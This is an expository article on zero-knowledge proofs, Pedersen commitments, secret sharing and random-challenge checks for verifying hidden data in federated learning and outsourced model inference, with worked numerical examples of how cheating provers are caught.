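# Zero-knowledge proofs and challenge-response checks on private data in machine learning

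## Commitments, challenges and zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. For a long time it had only narrow practical uses, such as showing knowledge of a secret key without sending it. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) recounts how general-purpose versions, which can handle any computation, became fast enough for real use only in the last decade or so. There are many reasons to want them in machine learning, where the data are often private and the parties who hold the data often have little reason to trust one another.

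Three hospitals, for example, want a model that helps doctors read brain scans. Each has too few scans to train a good one alone, and data protection law stops them from pooling their records. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce its system, RiseFL. The usual solution to the hospitals' problem is federated learning, in which the model goes to each hospital and the data stay there.

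A model of this sort is a long list of numbers, called parameters. The gradient is a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the model's error on some data changes as that parameter changes. Training repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error. In federated learning, a central server sends the current parameters to all the hospitals. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own patients' data and sends it back as its "model update". The server adds up the updates, adjusts the shared model and starts the next round.

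No scan leaves its hospital, but Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a server recovered sensitive training data from an update with high probability. The hospitals therefore use secure aggregation, which hides each update and lets the server compute only the sum. But a hospital can then put anything it likes into its update, including a vector so large that it outweighs the other two, or one that plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that certain inputs trigger. The hospitals can agree on a rule, such as a maximum length for each update, but the server cannot inspect the hidden updates to enforce it. Each hospital therefore has to prove that its update obeys the rule.

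### What counts as a proof

The hospital that makes the claim is the prover, and the server that checks it is the verifier. The two exchange messages, with the verifier making some random choices, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

Such an exchange needs completeness and a low soundness error. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim passes, always or with a stated high probability. The soundness error is the highest probability with which a false claim passes, whatever the prover does. Thaler's formal definition allows a soundness error of up to one third. This limit is only a convention, because repeating the check quickly reduces the error. Cryptographic applications typically require an error below 2^−128.

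Cryptographers call a system a proof, in the strict sense, if its soundness guarantee holds even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. They call it an argument if the guarantee holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Convincing arguments for false statements can exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation, such as breaking a cryptosystem. Most practical systems for checking hidden data are arguments, though most people call them proofs.

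Zero knowledge is harder to define, because it is not obvious how to show that a conversation teaches the verifier nothing. The standard definition uses a simulator, an efficient program that receives the statement but not the prover's secret and writes fake conversations between prover and verifier. If the fake conversations follow the same probability distribution as the real ones, the verifier could have worked out anything it learns from a real conversation without the prover, by running the simulator. Weaker versions of the definition require only that no efficient program can tell the real and fake conversations apart.

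Under the definition of zero knowledge, a proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A hospital that proves it has fewer than ten patients with a rare tumour reveals that fact to the server.

### Commitments

The check works only if the hospital cannot change its update partway through, so the hospital first sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the update without revealing it. Thaler compares a commitment to a locked box that the committer hands over while keeping the key. A commitment must be hiding, so that the verifier cannot learn the update from it, and binding, so that the committer cannot later substitute a different update.

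The scheme that RiseFL and many other systems use is due to Torben Pedersen. It works in a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, and here one with a prime number p of elements, each of which is a power of a single element g. A second element h is also public. To commit to a number x, the committer picks a random r and publishes

C(x, r) = g^x h^r.

To open the commitment later, it reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute the value.

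A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. The powers of 2 take eleven different values before they repeat, so exponents count modulo 11. A commitment to 5 with r = 2 is 2^5 · 3^2 = 288, which leaves 12 on division by 23. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody can learn anything about the 5 from the 12, because for every x from 0 to 10 exactly one r produces 12. The hiding is therefore perfect.

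The same fact threatens binding. The pair x = 6, r = 6 also gives 12, so a committer who found it could claim to have committed to 6. Anyone who knows that 3 is the eighth power of 2 modulo 23 can easily find this pair, and in a group this small, trial and error quickly finds the exponent 8. In a large group, finding the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, and binding depends on that being infeasible. Curve25519, a popular group built from an elliptic curve, has about 2^252 usable elements, and according to Thaler, the best classical attack takes roughly the square root of that many steps. Whoever sets up the scheme must also choose g and h so that nobody knows the exponent linking them.

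Pedersen commitments owe much of their popularity to a simple rule of exponents:

C(x₁, r₁) · C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂).

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden values. In the toy group, C(4, 6) is 3, and 12 · 3 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23, the same as C(9, 8). The server can therefore multiply the hospitals' commitments, coordinate by coordinate, to get a commitment to the sum of their updates without seeing any of them. Updates consist of decimal fractions, so Zhu and colleagues first round them to a fixed number of places and treat them as whole numbers. There is no similar shortcut for multiplying hidden values. To show that one hidden number is the square of another, a hospital has to commit to both and supply a separate proof. Proofs about an update's length need this extra step because the length is calculated from the squares of the coordinates.

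Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer could break the discrete logarithm assumption. In December 2026, a joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name an algorithm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) places the weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which Pedersen commitments usually use. The labs have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot yet say how much this weakens binding. If discrete logarithms did become easy to compute, cheating hospitals could reopen their commitments to any values they chose, but perfect hiding would survive, and old commitments would still reveal nothing about anyone's scans.

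A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a committer commit to a whole database with less computation and without relying on discrete logarithms. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short string. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The committer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. This value, the root, is the commitment. To reveal one record, the committer sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. With about a million records the path has 20 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the committer sends 640 bytes of hashes with the record. To reveal two different records for the same position, the committer would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

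Thaler gives the example of a hospital that publishes the hash of a massive patient database and later proves that it ran a particular analysis on that same database. With medical data, it is important that the committer mixes a random string into each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider can uncover a guessable record by hashing every plausible one and comparing the results. Hash trees also can't be used to add committed values, because multiplying or summing two roots gives a meaningless string, so systems that need the sum of many updates tend to use Pedersen commitments.

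### Splitting a secret between servers

Commitments let the server hold a sealed sum, and secret sharing provides a way to open that sum and nothing else. In the simplest version, each hospital splits its number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, one for each of two servers.

Suppose three hospitals hold the values 12, 7 and 30, and everyone calculates modulo 101. The first hospital draws a random number, 58, sends it to server A, and sends 12 − 58, which is 55 modulo 101, to server B. In the same way, the second hospital sends 93 to A and 15 to B, and the third sends 20 and 10. Each share on its own is uniformly random and reveals nothing about the hospital's value. Server A adds its three shares and gets 70, and server B gets 80. The two totals add up to 150, which is 49 modulo 101, the sum of 12, 7 and 30. For vectors, the hospitals do the same in every coordinate.

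The scheme fails completely if the two servers collude, so they should belong to organisations with little reason to do so. RiseFL avoids the second server by using Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, in which a party makes its secret the constant term of a random polynomial and hands out the polynomial's values at n different points as shares. Any t of the n shares are enough to recover the secret, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The hospitals use this scheme to split their random numbers r among themselves. The server then learns only the sum of the r's for the updates it has accepted, which it needs to open the product of the corresponding commitments.

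Secret sharing does not check the values being shared. A hospital can split an absurdly large update as easily as an honest one, and the shares look equally random.

### Commit, challenge, response

Nearly all the checks follow a three-message pattern. Claus Schnorr's protocol is the standard small example, and the Internet-Draft *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) is now specifying a general form of it for engineers.

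This example again uses powers of 2 modulo 23. The prover has published 13 and claims to know a secret exponent w with 2^w = 13. The secret is 7, and the prover does not want to reveal it.

1. Commit. The prover picks a random number k, say 4, and sends a = 2^4 = 16.
2. Challenge. The verifier picks a random number e between 0 and 10, say 3, and sends it.
3. Response. The prover sends z = k + e·w = 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

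The verifier checks that 2^z equals a · 13^e modulo 23. The left side is 2^3 = 8. On the right, 13^3 reduces to 12, and 16 · 12 = 192 reduces to 8. The two sides match, so the verifier accepts. The secret stays safe because the prover chooses k at random and never reveals it, so z on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10.

The exchange is convincing because anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message can compute the secret, and in that sense already knows it. If the prover had sent the same 16 but received the challenge 5, its response would have been 4 + 35 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. Subtracting the two responses eliminates k and leaves 2w = 3 modulo 11, so w = 7. A prover who does not know the secret can prepare a correct response to at most one challenge. Its chance of success is at most one in eleven in the toy group and negligible in a group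 of realistic size. Protocols with this property are proofs of knowledge, which show that the prover has the secret and not just that one exists.

A cheating prover that does not know w can still pass the check if it learns the challenge early. Suppose it knows that e will be 3. It picks a response first, say z = 5, and works backwards to the first message that fits, 2^5 / 13^3 = 18 modulo 23. It sends 18, receives the challenge 3, and answers 5. The verifier computes 18 · 12 = 216, which leaves 9 modulo 23. Since 2^5 also leaves 9, the check passes.

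The prover must fix its first message before it can predict the challenge. Anyone who already knows the challenge can work backwards from it to write a valid-looking conversation, which is exactly what the simulator does, but only someone with the secret can reliably produce one live, in the right order. This is how the protocol can be both zero-knowledge and convincing. Because a conversation can be faked afterwards, a recording proves nothing to a third party who did not see the challenge chosen.

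The simulation assumes that the verifier chooses challenges at random, so Thaler describes Schnorr's protocol as honest-verifier zero-knowledge. The prover must also never use the same k twice, because the subtraction above would then reveal its secret to the verifier. Orrù and Yun require that this private state be used only once.

A live exchange with every verifier is often inconvenient. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenge with a hash of the statement and the first message. The prover can then compute the challenge alone, but only after fixing the first message.

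The same three steps work for a Pedersen commitment, with two secrets instead of one. A hospital that has published C(x, r) sends a commitment to a random number, receives e, and returns two responses, one for x and one for r. This proves to the server that the hospital knows x and r, but does not yet show whether x obeys the rules.

### What a party may want to prove

The rules a hospital might have to satisfy call for quite different kinds of claim.

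- These vectors are the same. The update a hospital commits to for the server should be the one it splits into shares, and not a better-behaved twin.
- This vector is small. The length of the update, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, stays below an agreed bound. This is the claim RiseFL checks.
- This model came from this dataset. The hospital ran the stated training algorithm on the records it committed to, and the committed model is what came out.
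- This dataset has this property. No patient in it is under eighteen, for instance, or at least 40 per cent are women.
- This dataset is authentic. The scans come from real patients. Arithmetic on committed numbers cannot establish this by itself, since invented scans commit just as well, so the claim needs a signature from someone or something at the source, such as the scanner.

Equality is the easiest of these to prove, and for single numbers it needs no new tools. If two commitments hide the same x, dividing one by the other cancels g^x and leaves only a power of h. The hospital then uses Schnorr's protocol to show that it knows the exponent. If the hidden numbers differ, a power of g remains in the quotient, and the hospital cannot write the quotient as a power of h without solving a discrete logarithm. Each proof takes little computation, but proving equality coordinate by coordinate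 for an update to a model with a million parameters requires a million proofs.

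## Checking hidden vectors with a random challenge vector

A random challenge can replace those million proofs with one. To test whether two hidden vectors a and b are equal, the verifier draws a random vector c of the same length once the prover can no longer change a or b. The prover answers with the inner products c·a and c·b, each computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. These inner products always match if a and b are equal and almost never match otherwise.

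Suppose the prover claims that a = (3, 1, 4) and b = (3, 2, 4) are equal, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The verifier draws c = (17, 60, 88). Then c·a is 51 + 60 + 352 = 463, which is 59 modulo 101, and c·b is 51 + 120 + 352 = 523, which is 18, so the claim fails. Since the vectors differ only by 1 in the second entry, the inner products differ by the second entry of c. The false claim passes only if that entry is 0, which has probability 1/101.

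If the vectors differ by (2, 0, 5), the false claim passes when 2c₁ + 5c₃ is 0 modulo 101. For any c₃, exactly one of the 101 possible values of c₁ makes this true, so the chance is still 1/101. The same argument works for any nonzero difference and any prime modulus p. Once every entry of c is fixed except one where the vectors differ, exactly one value of that entry lets the false claim pass, because every nonzero number has an inverse modulo a prime. The chance is therefore 1/p, regardless of how long the vectors are or how many of their entries differ.

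As in Schnorr's protocol, the prover must commit to the vector a before learning the challenge c. A prover who knows in advance that c will be (17, 60, 88) can replace a with (63, 85, 4), a very different vector that also gives 59.

The verifier can run this test without seeing either vector. If the prover has made a Pedersen commitment to each entry of a, anyone can raise the first commitment to the power c₁, the second to the power c₂ and so on, and multiply the results. By the rule of exponents, the product is a commitment to c·a. The verifier does the same for b, and the prover then gives a single equality proof for the two resulting commitments. But for each vector, the prover still has to make a million commitments and the verifier has to compute a million powers. These operations are slow, so a practical system has to avoid most of them.

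### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the best-known use of this idea in 1977. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check draws a random vector v and compares Cv with A(Bv), which takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

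If C is wrong, at least one of its rows differs from the correct row. In that row, comparing Cv with A(Bv) is the linear test above with v as the challenge vector, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

Much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and engineers now use the check when a fast but untrusted chip or server does the multiplying. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a protected module sends a multiplication to an ordinary graphics processor. The module records the exact operands and fixes the claimed product before it draws its secret random vectors.

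The check saves no computation when the job is to multiply one matrix by one vector. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) considers a user with a laptop who wants a remote server to run a large public model. The server returns a vector y that should equal Mx. To test this with a random vector r, the laptop would have to compute r·M, which takes as many multiplications as Mx. If most entries of r are zero, the laptop needs only a few rows of M, but the check can easily miss errors. For example, if y has 10,000 entries and r has only 100 nonzero entries, a single wrong entry in y goes undetected 99 per cent of the time.

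Merbaum and colleagues fix the shortcut with an error-correcting code, which turns a difference in one entry into differences in many entries of a longer vector. A sparse challenge is then likely to check at least one of them. Encoding the matrix is slow, but the model is public, so anyone can do it once in advance. With this method, a laptop and a desktop computer generated text from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster than by running it themselves.

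These models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, so even an honest answer may not match exactly. Merbaum and colleagues convert the numbers to integers before each multiplication, which changed a standard measure of the models' prediction quality by at most 0.2 per cent. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) keeps the floating-point numbers and uses a variant of Freivalds' check with normally distributed challenges, so the simple counting argument behind the 1/p bound no longer applies.

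In all these cases, the verifier knows the matrices. An auditor who holds only a commitment to a company's secret weights cannot compute the projections unaided. As *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes, the auditor needs the weights themselves, authenticated openings of the commitment, or some further proof.

### P4P and the same data in every round

Secret sharing avoids this problem with little computation, because two servers can each project their own share of a vector that neither can see. Duan, Canny and Zhan (2010) used this principle to build *P4P* (Peers for Privacy), a system for large groups of users.

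The main example is a group of film fans who want recommendations without showing anyone their ratings. Each user holds a vector a with one entry per film. Stacked together, these vectors form a matrix A, and singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the main patterns of taste in it. A server runs an existing program that produces a public vector v in each round. The server then needs the sum of (a·v)a over all users, where a·v is the inner product of a and v. Each user computes their own term locally and splits it between two servers, as the hospitals did with their numbers, so that the servers learn only the total.

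The users could avoid the rounds by submitting every product of two of their own entries at the start, but with a million films, each user would have to upload 16 terabytes. Rounds require far smaller uploads, but they let a user cheat by using different ratings in different rounds. Duan and colleagues warn that this could keep the computation from ever converging, whereas false ratings used consistently would generally just add noise.

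Duan and Canny, who later worked on P4P, addressed a simpler version of the problem in *Zero-knowledge test of vector equivalence granulation of user data with privacy* (2006), which presented a test of whether hidden vectors are equal. This test is not enough for P4P, because an honest user submits a different vector each time. The servers have to check that the new vector, d, equals (a·v)a for the same a as before.

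If d = (a·v)a, then taking the dot product of both sides with a random vector c gives c·d = (a·v)(c·a). This reduces a claim about a million entries to a claim about the three numbers c·d, a·v and c·a. The check below uses φ, the paper's symbol for the secret-sharing modulus. In the example, φ is 101, the user's data are a = (3, 1, 4), and the server has published v = (2, 5, 1). Since a·v is 15, the correct input is d = (45, 15, 60).

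1. Input. The user splits d into (10, 70, 33) for server 1 and (35, 46, 27) for server 2. The servers still hold their shares of a from the start of the computation, (50, 20, 90) and (54, 82, 15).
2. Challenge. Only now does server 1 broadcast a random number, the seed. The user and both servers feed it into the same public pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long random-looking sequence. All three get the same challenge vector, say c = (17, 60, 88), and nobody has to transmit it.
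3. Projections of the original data. The user projects each share of a onto c and gets 72 and 88, which add up to x = 160. Projecting the shares onto v gives 88 and 28, which add up to y = 116. The user commits to these four numbers and to the product z = 160 · 116 = 18,560, and proves in zero knowledge that z is the product of x and y. The user then opens the commitments to 72 and 88 for server 1, and those to 88 and 28 for server 2. Each server recomputes its two numbers from its own share of a.
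4. Projection of the new input. The user projects the shares of d onto c, gets 2 and 75, and commits to them. Each server again checks its own number. The total is 77.
5. Comparison. The two results, 18,560 and 77, should be equal modulo 101, and they are, because they differ by 183 · 101. The user shows this without revealing the totals, by committing to two correction terms, −11,615 and 6,868, and proving that each is a multiple of 101. A last proof shows that both sides come to the same number once corrected, which here is 6,945.

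The openings in steps 3 and 4 reveal nothing, since each server could have computed those numbers by itself, but they stop the user from lying about the projections. If the user had submitted (45, 16, 60), the total in step 4 would have been 36 modulo 101, and no multiple of 101 would have made up the difference.

Duan and colleagues prove that an honest user always passes, that a cheating user passes with probability at most 1/φ, and that the check is zero-knowledge. With the 62-bit modulus used in their experiments, 1/φ is less than 1 in 2 × 10^18. Repeating the test with fresh challenges would further lower a cheating user's chance of passing.

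The guarantee also depends on the servers following the protocol. If server 1 chose the seed early and told a friend, the friend could prepare a false d that passes the check. Duan and colleagues assume the servers won't cheat, even if they are curious about the data. They argue that a cloud company sells computing time, has no use for other people's film ratings and would lose business if caught cheating.

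### Why the cost hardly depends on the length of the vector

P4P uses two kinds of arithmetic, one much slower than the other. In the 2010 experiments, adding two 64-bit integers took 2.7 nanoseconds. Raising a number to a power in the 1024-bit group used for commitments took 5.86 milliseconds, about two million times as long. At that speed, one exponentiation per entry of a million-entry vector would have taken more than an hour and a half.

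In the consistency check, the user and the servers generate c and compute the inner products on ordinary machine integers, and only this computation grows with the vector's length. They use commitments and proofs only after the projections have reduced the vectors to a handful of numbers. Each check takes nine commitments, three product proofs (two of them for the multiples of φ) and one equality proof, regardless of the vector's length. Duan and colleagues measured about 179 milliseconds of this work for the user and 213 for each server.

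The servers' work grows with the number of users. One of the test datasets held ratings of 1,648 films by 74,424 people. On a single machine, each round took about six hours, and at 213 milliseconds per user, the consistency checks would account for more than four of those hours. The full computation took 70 rounds, or 420 hours. Each user's data can be processed independently, so many machines can share the work. Duan and colleagues estimated that renting enough machines from Amazon would cost about $15 in total.

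### When the modulus is not prime

The bound of 1/φ requires φ to be prime, which Duan and colleagues do not state in their theorem. They describe P4P as computing in a "small field", and the integers modulo φ form a field only if φ is prime. But they define φ simply as a small integer, for instance of 32 or 64 bits. In their proof, they reason that because c is random to the user, the gap between c·d and its correct value is a multiple of φ with probability 1/φ. This would follow if the gap were equally likely to take every value modulo φ, but it may not be if φ is not prime.

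The exact probability is not in the P4P paper, but it takes only a short derivation. Let e be the difference between the vector the user submitted and the correct one, and assume that e is not zero modulo φ. Let g be the greatest common divisor of φ and all the entries of e. Every entry of e is a multiple of g, so c·e is one too, and modulo φ it can take only the φ/g values 0, g, 2g and so on. It can take every one of these, because some whole-number combination of φ and the entries of e equals g. It also takes them equally often. If some vector c* gives the value 3g, for example, then adding c* to each vector that gives 0 produces exactly the vectors that give 3g. The false input therefore passes with probability

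1 / (φ/g) = g/φ.

If φ is prime, g must be 1, so the chance of passing is 1/φ, as in the theorem. If φ = 100 and e = (0, 50, 0), then g is 50 and the chance is 1/2, because 50 times the second entry of c is a multiple of 100 exactly when that entry is even. With e = (20, 50, 0), g is 10 and the chance is 1/10. The cheating user chooses e, so security depends on the worst-case chance, which is 1 divided by the smallest prime factor of φ.

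A modulus of 2^64 is the worst possible choice for this test, but a programmer could easily pick it because processors do arithmetic modulo 2^64 automatically. A user who adds 2^63 to one entry of d passes half the time, and the false entry shifts the corresponding entry of the total by half the range of possible values.

The same problem arises in *SPDZ2k* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 2018), a protocol that lets several parties compute on secret data modulo 2^k, chosen for the speed of its arithmetic. An inner product with a random vector does not reliably detect errors there, and the paper gives an error of 2^(k−1) as the bad case. The protocol therefore computes modulo a larger number, 2^(k+s), and guarantees only the lowest k bits of the result. The same change would help P4P. An error in the lowest k bits cannot be a multiple of 2^k, so g is at most 2^(k−1), and by the formula above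 the chance of passing is at most 2^(k−1)/2^(k+s), or 1/2^(s+1). Forty extra bits reduce it to about one in two trillion. *Schwartz-Zippel for multilinear polynomials mod N* (2022) bounds the error of a broader family of random tests with a composite modulus N, but only for polynomials that are coprime to N. For the linear test, this means g must be 1, which excludes differences like (0, 50, 0).

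The simplest fix for P4P is to choose a prime such as 2^61 − 1, which fits into a 64-bit word and so adds almost no overhead.

The proofs that the correction terms are multiples of φ need an extra check. Duan and colleagues build them from the product proof, by having the user show that the hidden term is φ times another hidden number. But committed numbers are exponents, which wrap around. In the toy group of the previous section they count modulo 11, where 3 · 9 = 27 is the same as 5, so a prover could pass off 5 as a multiple of 3. In a group of known prime order, every number is a "multiple" of φ in this sense, and a cheating user could choose a correction term to hide any discrepancy. The user therefore also has to prove that the other factor is too small for the product to wrap around. The paper's count of operations includes no such proof. Adding one for each correction term would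 close the gap, and the number of slow operations would still not depend on the length of the vector.

### What the check enforces

If φ is prime and the proofs are sound, users have to keep using the ratings they started with. The servers hold shares of each user's original vector and test every later input against them. If a user switches to different ratings, the test fails and the servers leave that user's input out of the total.

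The check is specific to the formula (a·v)a, which needs only one multiplication of hidden numbers after the projection. Duan and colleagues think other algorithms will probably need their own tools. For example, a hospital's gradient depends on its scans through a long chain of nonlinear steps, and a random projection of the gradient does not reduce that chain to a single product.

The check also can't establish whether the ratings were honest. A user who has seen none of the films can invent a vector, submit it at the start and be certain to pass every round. P4P's only defence against this is a separate initial proof that the length of the user's vector is below a public limit L.

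Even with that limit, a few cheaters can distort the results considerably. Duan and colleagues estimate the effect on the singular values, which measure how strong each pattern of taste is. They put the relative error below twice the square root of the fraction of cheaters if the lengths of honest users' vectors are spread evenly between 0 and L. For one cheater in a hundred users, the bound is 20 per cent. This is too optimistic, because they assume that a false vector lies within L of the true one, and two vectors shorter than L can be almost 2L apart if they point in opposite directions.

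## How many checks are enough, and when they are independent

The linear test modulo 101 can miss one false claim in 101, which is too many for a server that checks thousands of updates a day. The server can lower the error by repeating the test with a fresh challenge each time. If s is the soundness error of one check, a false claim passes each check with probability at most s, whatever happened in the earlier checks. It therefore passes all k checks with probability at most s^k.

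The table shows how quickly this shrinks for a check that a cheater passes half the time, for the test modulo 101, and for a test with an error of 2^−64.

| Error of one check | After 2 checks | After 10 checks | Checks needed for 2^−40 | Checks needed for 2^−128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 40 | 128 |
| 1/101 | 1/10,201 | about 1 in 10^20 | 7 | 20 |
| 2^−64 | 2^−128 | 2^−640 | 1 | 2 |

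Enlarging the modulus usually takes less time than repeating the test. Ten checks modulo 101 would take a P4P user about ten times as long as one check modulo a 62-bit prime, for a similar error. Repetition matters most when a larger modulus cannot lower the error, as in checks where the verifier picks one of two sealed messages for the prover to open.

Some checks, including certain tests of a vector's length, occasionally reject an honest prover, which the formula does not account for. An honest hospital that fails 1 per cent of checks passes forty in a row only 67 per cent of the time. The server could instead accept anyone who passes at least 36 of the 40. The honest hospital then fails about once in 20,000 attempts, but a cheater who passes each check half the time gets through about once in 11 million attempts, compared with once in a trillion if the server requires all forty.

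### Counting over a whole system

An error probability s that is tiny for one check may be too large for a system that runs a billion of them. Ten thousand phones that each send an update in a thousand rounds of training, for a hundred different models, produce 10^9 checks. If a cheater makes a false claim in every check, the expected number that pass is at most 10^9 · s, which is about 950 for s = 2^−20 and about 0.001 for s = 2^−40. With the smaller s, the chance that any false claim passes is therefore at most one in a thousand.

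Expected values add up whether or not the events are independent, so these figures hold even if all the cheaters work together. They are also overestimates, because most participants are usually honest. If only one claim in a thousand is false, an error of 2^−20 lets through about one false claim.

How many false claims a system can tolerate depends on the harm each can do. A film recommender can still work with 950 bad ratings, but a single oversized update can ruin a model. To keep the chance of accepting any false claim below one in a million over 10^9 checks, a designer needs an error of 10^−15 per check, or about 2^−50.

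### What makes checks independent

The prover must not be able to predict a challenge from what it knows when it commits to its claim. The verifier therefore draws a new challenge each time, after the prover has committed, and gives the prover no influence over the choice.

Suppose the correct vector is (3, 1, 4), a cheater has committed to (3, 2, 4), and the verifier draws c = (17, 0, 88). The vectors differ only in the second entry, which c multiplies by 0, so both inner products are 100 modulo 101. If the verifier restarts its generator from the same seed for each of forty checks, it gets the same c and compares 100 with 100 every time. The probability of error is still 1/101, not the 1/101^40 that independent draws would give. A cheater who notices the reuse can also put any value in the second entry from then on.

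A leaked seed is worse, even if it produces forty different challenge vectors. A false vector passes if its difference from the correct one has an inner product of 0 with every challenge. A cheater who knows in advance that the challenges will be (17, 60, 88) and (1, 1, 1) can solve two equations to find the difference (28, 30, 43), whose inner products with them are 6,060 and 101, both multiples of 101. Forty known challenges give forty equations, which always have a nonzero solution if the vector has more than forty entries, so the cheater can pass all forty checks with a false vector.

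A short seed causes the same problem even if it never leaks. A generator with a 16-bit seed can produce only 65,536 different sets of challenges, and a cheater can list them all beforehand. If each set has forty challenges, the cheater must satisfy forty equations for each seed. A vector with a million entries can satisfy up to 999,999 equations at once, which is enough for 24,999 seeds, so the cheater passes at least 38 per cent of the time. With a 128-bit seed, the same method covers a negligible fraction of the seeds.

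More verifiers don't necessarily mean more independent checks. If five auditors download the same public seed and feed it to the same generator, they all compute the same inner product and miss the same false claims, so the error stays at 1/101, as it would with one auditor. If each drew their own seed after the prover had committed, the error would fall to about one in 10.5 billion. They could also share one long, unpredictable seed and each use a different part of the generator's output, but then leaking that seed would defeat all five checks.

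A cheater with a 1/101 chance of passing each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts, so the verifier has to limit the number of attempts and include retries in its total count of checks. It should also count a connection that drops after the challenge as a failed attempt. Otherwise, a prover can look at each challenge, disconnect if it cannot answer, and try again. If the prover makes a new commitment after a failure, the verifier must draw a new challenge, because the prover has already seen the old one.

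### One after another, or all at once

Sequential repetition finishes each run of a protocol before starting the next. The verifier draws a fresh challenge only after the prover has answered the earlier ones, so the error falls from s for one run to s^k for k runs, in both proofs and arguments. The delays add up, so if each run needs one round trip of a tenth of a second, forty runs take four seconds.

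In parallel repetition, the prover sends the first messages of all forty runs together, the verifier replies with all forty challenges, and the prover then sends all forty responses. For proofs in the strict sense, which hold against provers with unlimited computing power, this lowers the error as quickly as running the checks one after another. Cryptographers assumed the same was true of arguments, which hold only against provers with limited computing power, until 1997. That year, *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, by Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, presented four-message protocols whose error does not fall under parallel repetition.

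Haitner (2009) illustrates the failure with safes, which stand for commitments. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and gives the safe to the prover. The prover then gives the verifier a safe of its own, and may not return the one it received. Both sides open their safes, and the verifier accepts if the bits match. The prover cannot see into the verifier's safe, so it has to guess the bit, and it passes half the time.

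A prover that guesses separately in two parallel runs passes both a quarter of the time. It can raise this to half by submitting the verifier's safe from run 1 as its own safe in run 2, and the verifier's safe from run 2 as its own in run 1. When the verifier reveals how to open its safes, the prover uses the same information to open its own. Both runs then compare the same two bits, so the prover passes both whenever the bits match. The prover cannot make this swap in sequential runs, because the verifier has not yet locked its second safe when the first run ends.

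This does not contradict the result for proofs, because the protocol with safes is only an argument. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so a prover with unlimited computing power could either read the verifier's bit or change its own, and would win even a single run. Haitner credits Pietrzak and Wikström's *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* with a single protocol whose error stays at one half for any feasible number of parallel runs, not just two.

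The usual checks on hidden data do not have this problem, because they follow a commit, challenge, response pattern, and Bellare and colleagues proved that parallel repetition works for arguments with at most three messages. Later work extended this result to public-coin protocols, in which the verifier sends only its random choices and so sends no sealed value that a prover could swap between runs. For all other arguments, Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* gives a slight modification that makes parallel repetition work but slightly raises the error in each run.

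### Spot checks of records

An auditor can also test a dataset by opening a few records at random. Suppose a hospital has committed to its records with a hash tree and a fraction f of them are false. A random record is sound with probability 1 − f, so k random records all turn out sound with probability

(1 − f)^k.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, the auditor needs 459 samples to find at least one with 99 per cent certainty. If one record in a million is false, it needs about 4.6 million. As a rule of thumb, the auditor needs 4.6/f samples for 99 per cent certainty, where f is the fraction of records that are false.

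If the dataset has only a million records, 4.6 million samples are more than the whole dataset. The formula allows the auditor to draw the same record twice, which hardly matters when the samples are a small part of the data. An auditor who never repeats a record would need to check 990,000 records to have a 99 per cent chance of finding a single false one.

Spot checks are therefore good at finding widespread tampering but nearly useless against a few well-chosen changes. The auditor must also be able to recognise a false record, for example by comparing it with the clinic's original. Checking 459 samples discloses 459 patients' records to the auditor, and the hashes, at 640 bytes per sample, add about 294 kilobytes on top of the records themselves.

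A random linear challenge works much better for comparing two vectors, because it detects a change to one entry in a million as reliably as a change to half of them.

### Making every change visible

An error-correcting code can make spot checks similarly powerful. A Reed–Solomon code treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at many points. For example, the data (3, 1) become the line 3 + x, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4, 5 and 6. If someone changes the data to (3, 2), the line becomes 3 + 2x and the values become 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing one of the two numbers changed three of the four values, because two different lines meet at most at one point.

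The same approach works for long data. A code's rate is the data's length divided by the encoding's length. At a rate of 1/2, any two valid encodings differ in more than half of their positions. Proof systems that rely only on hash functions use such codes to check very large computations. The prover encodes its data, commits to the encoding with a hash tree, and opens a few random positions.

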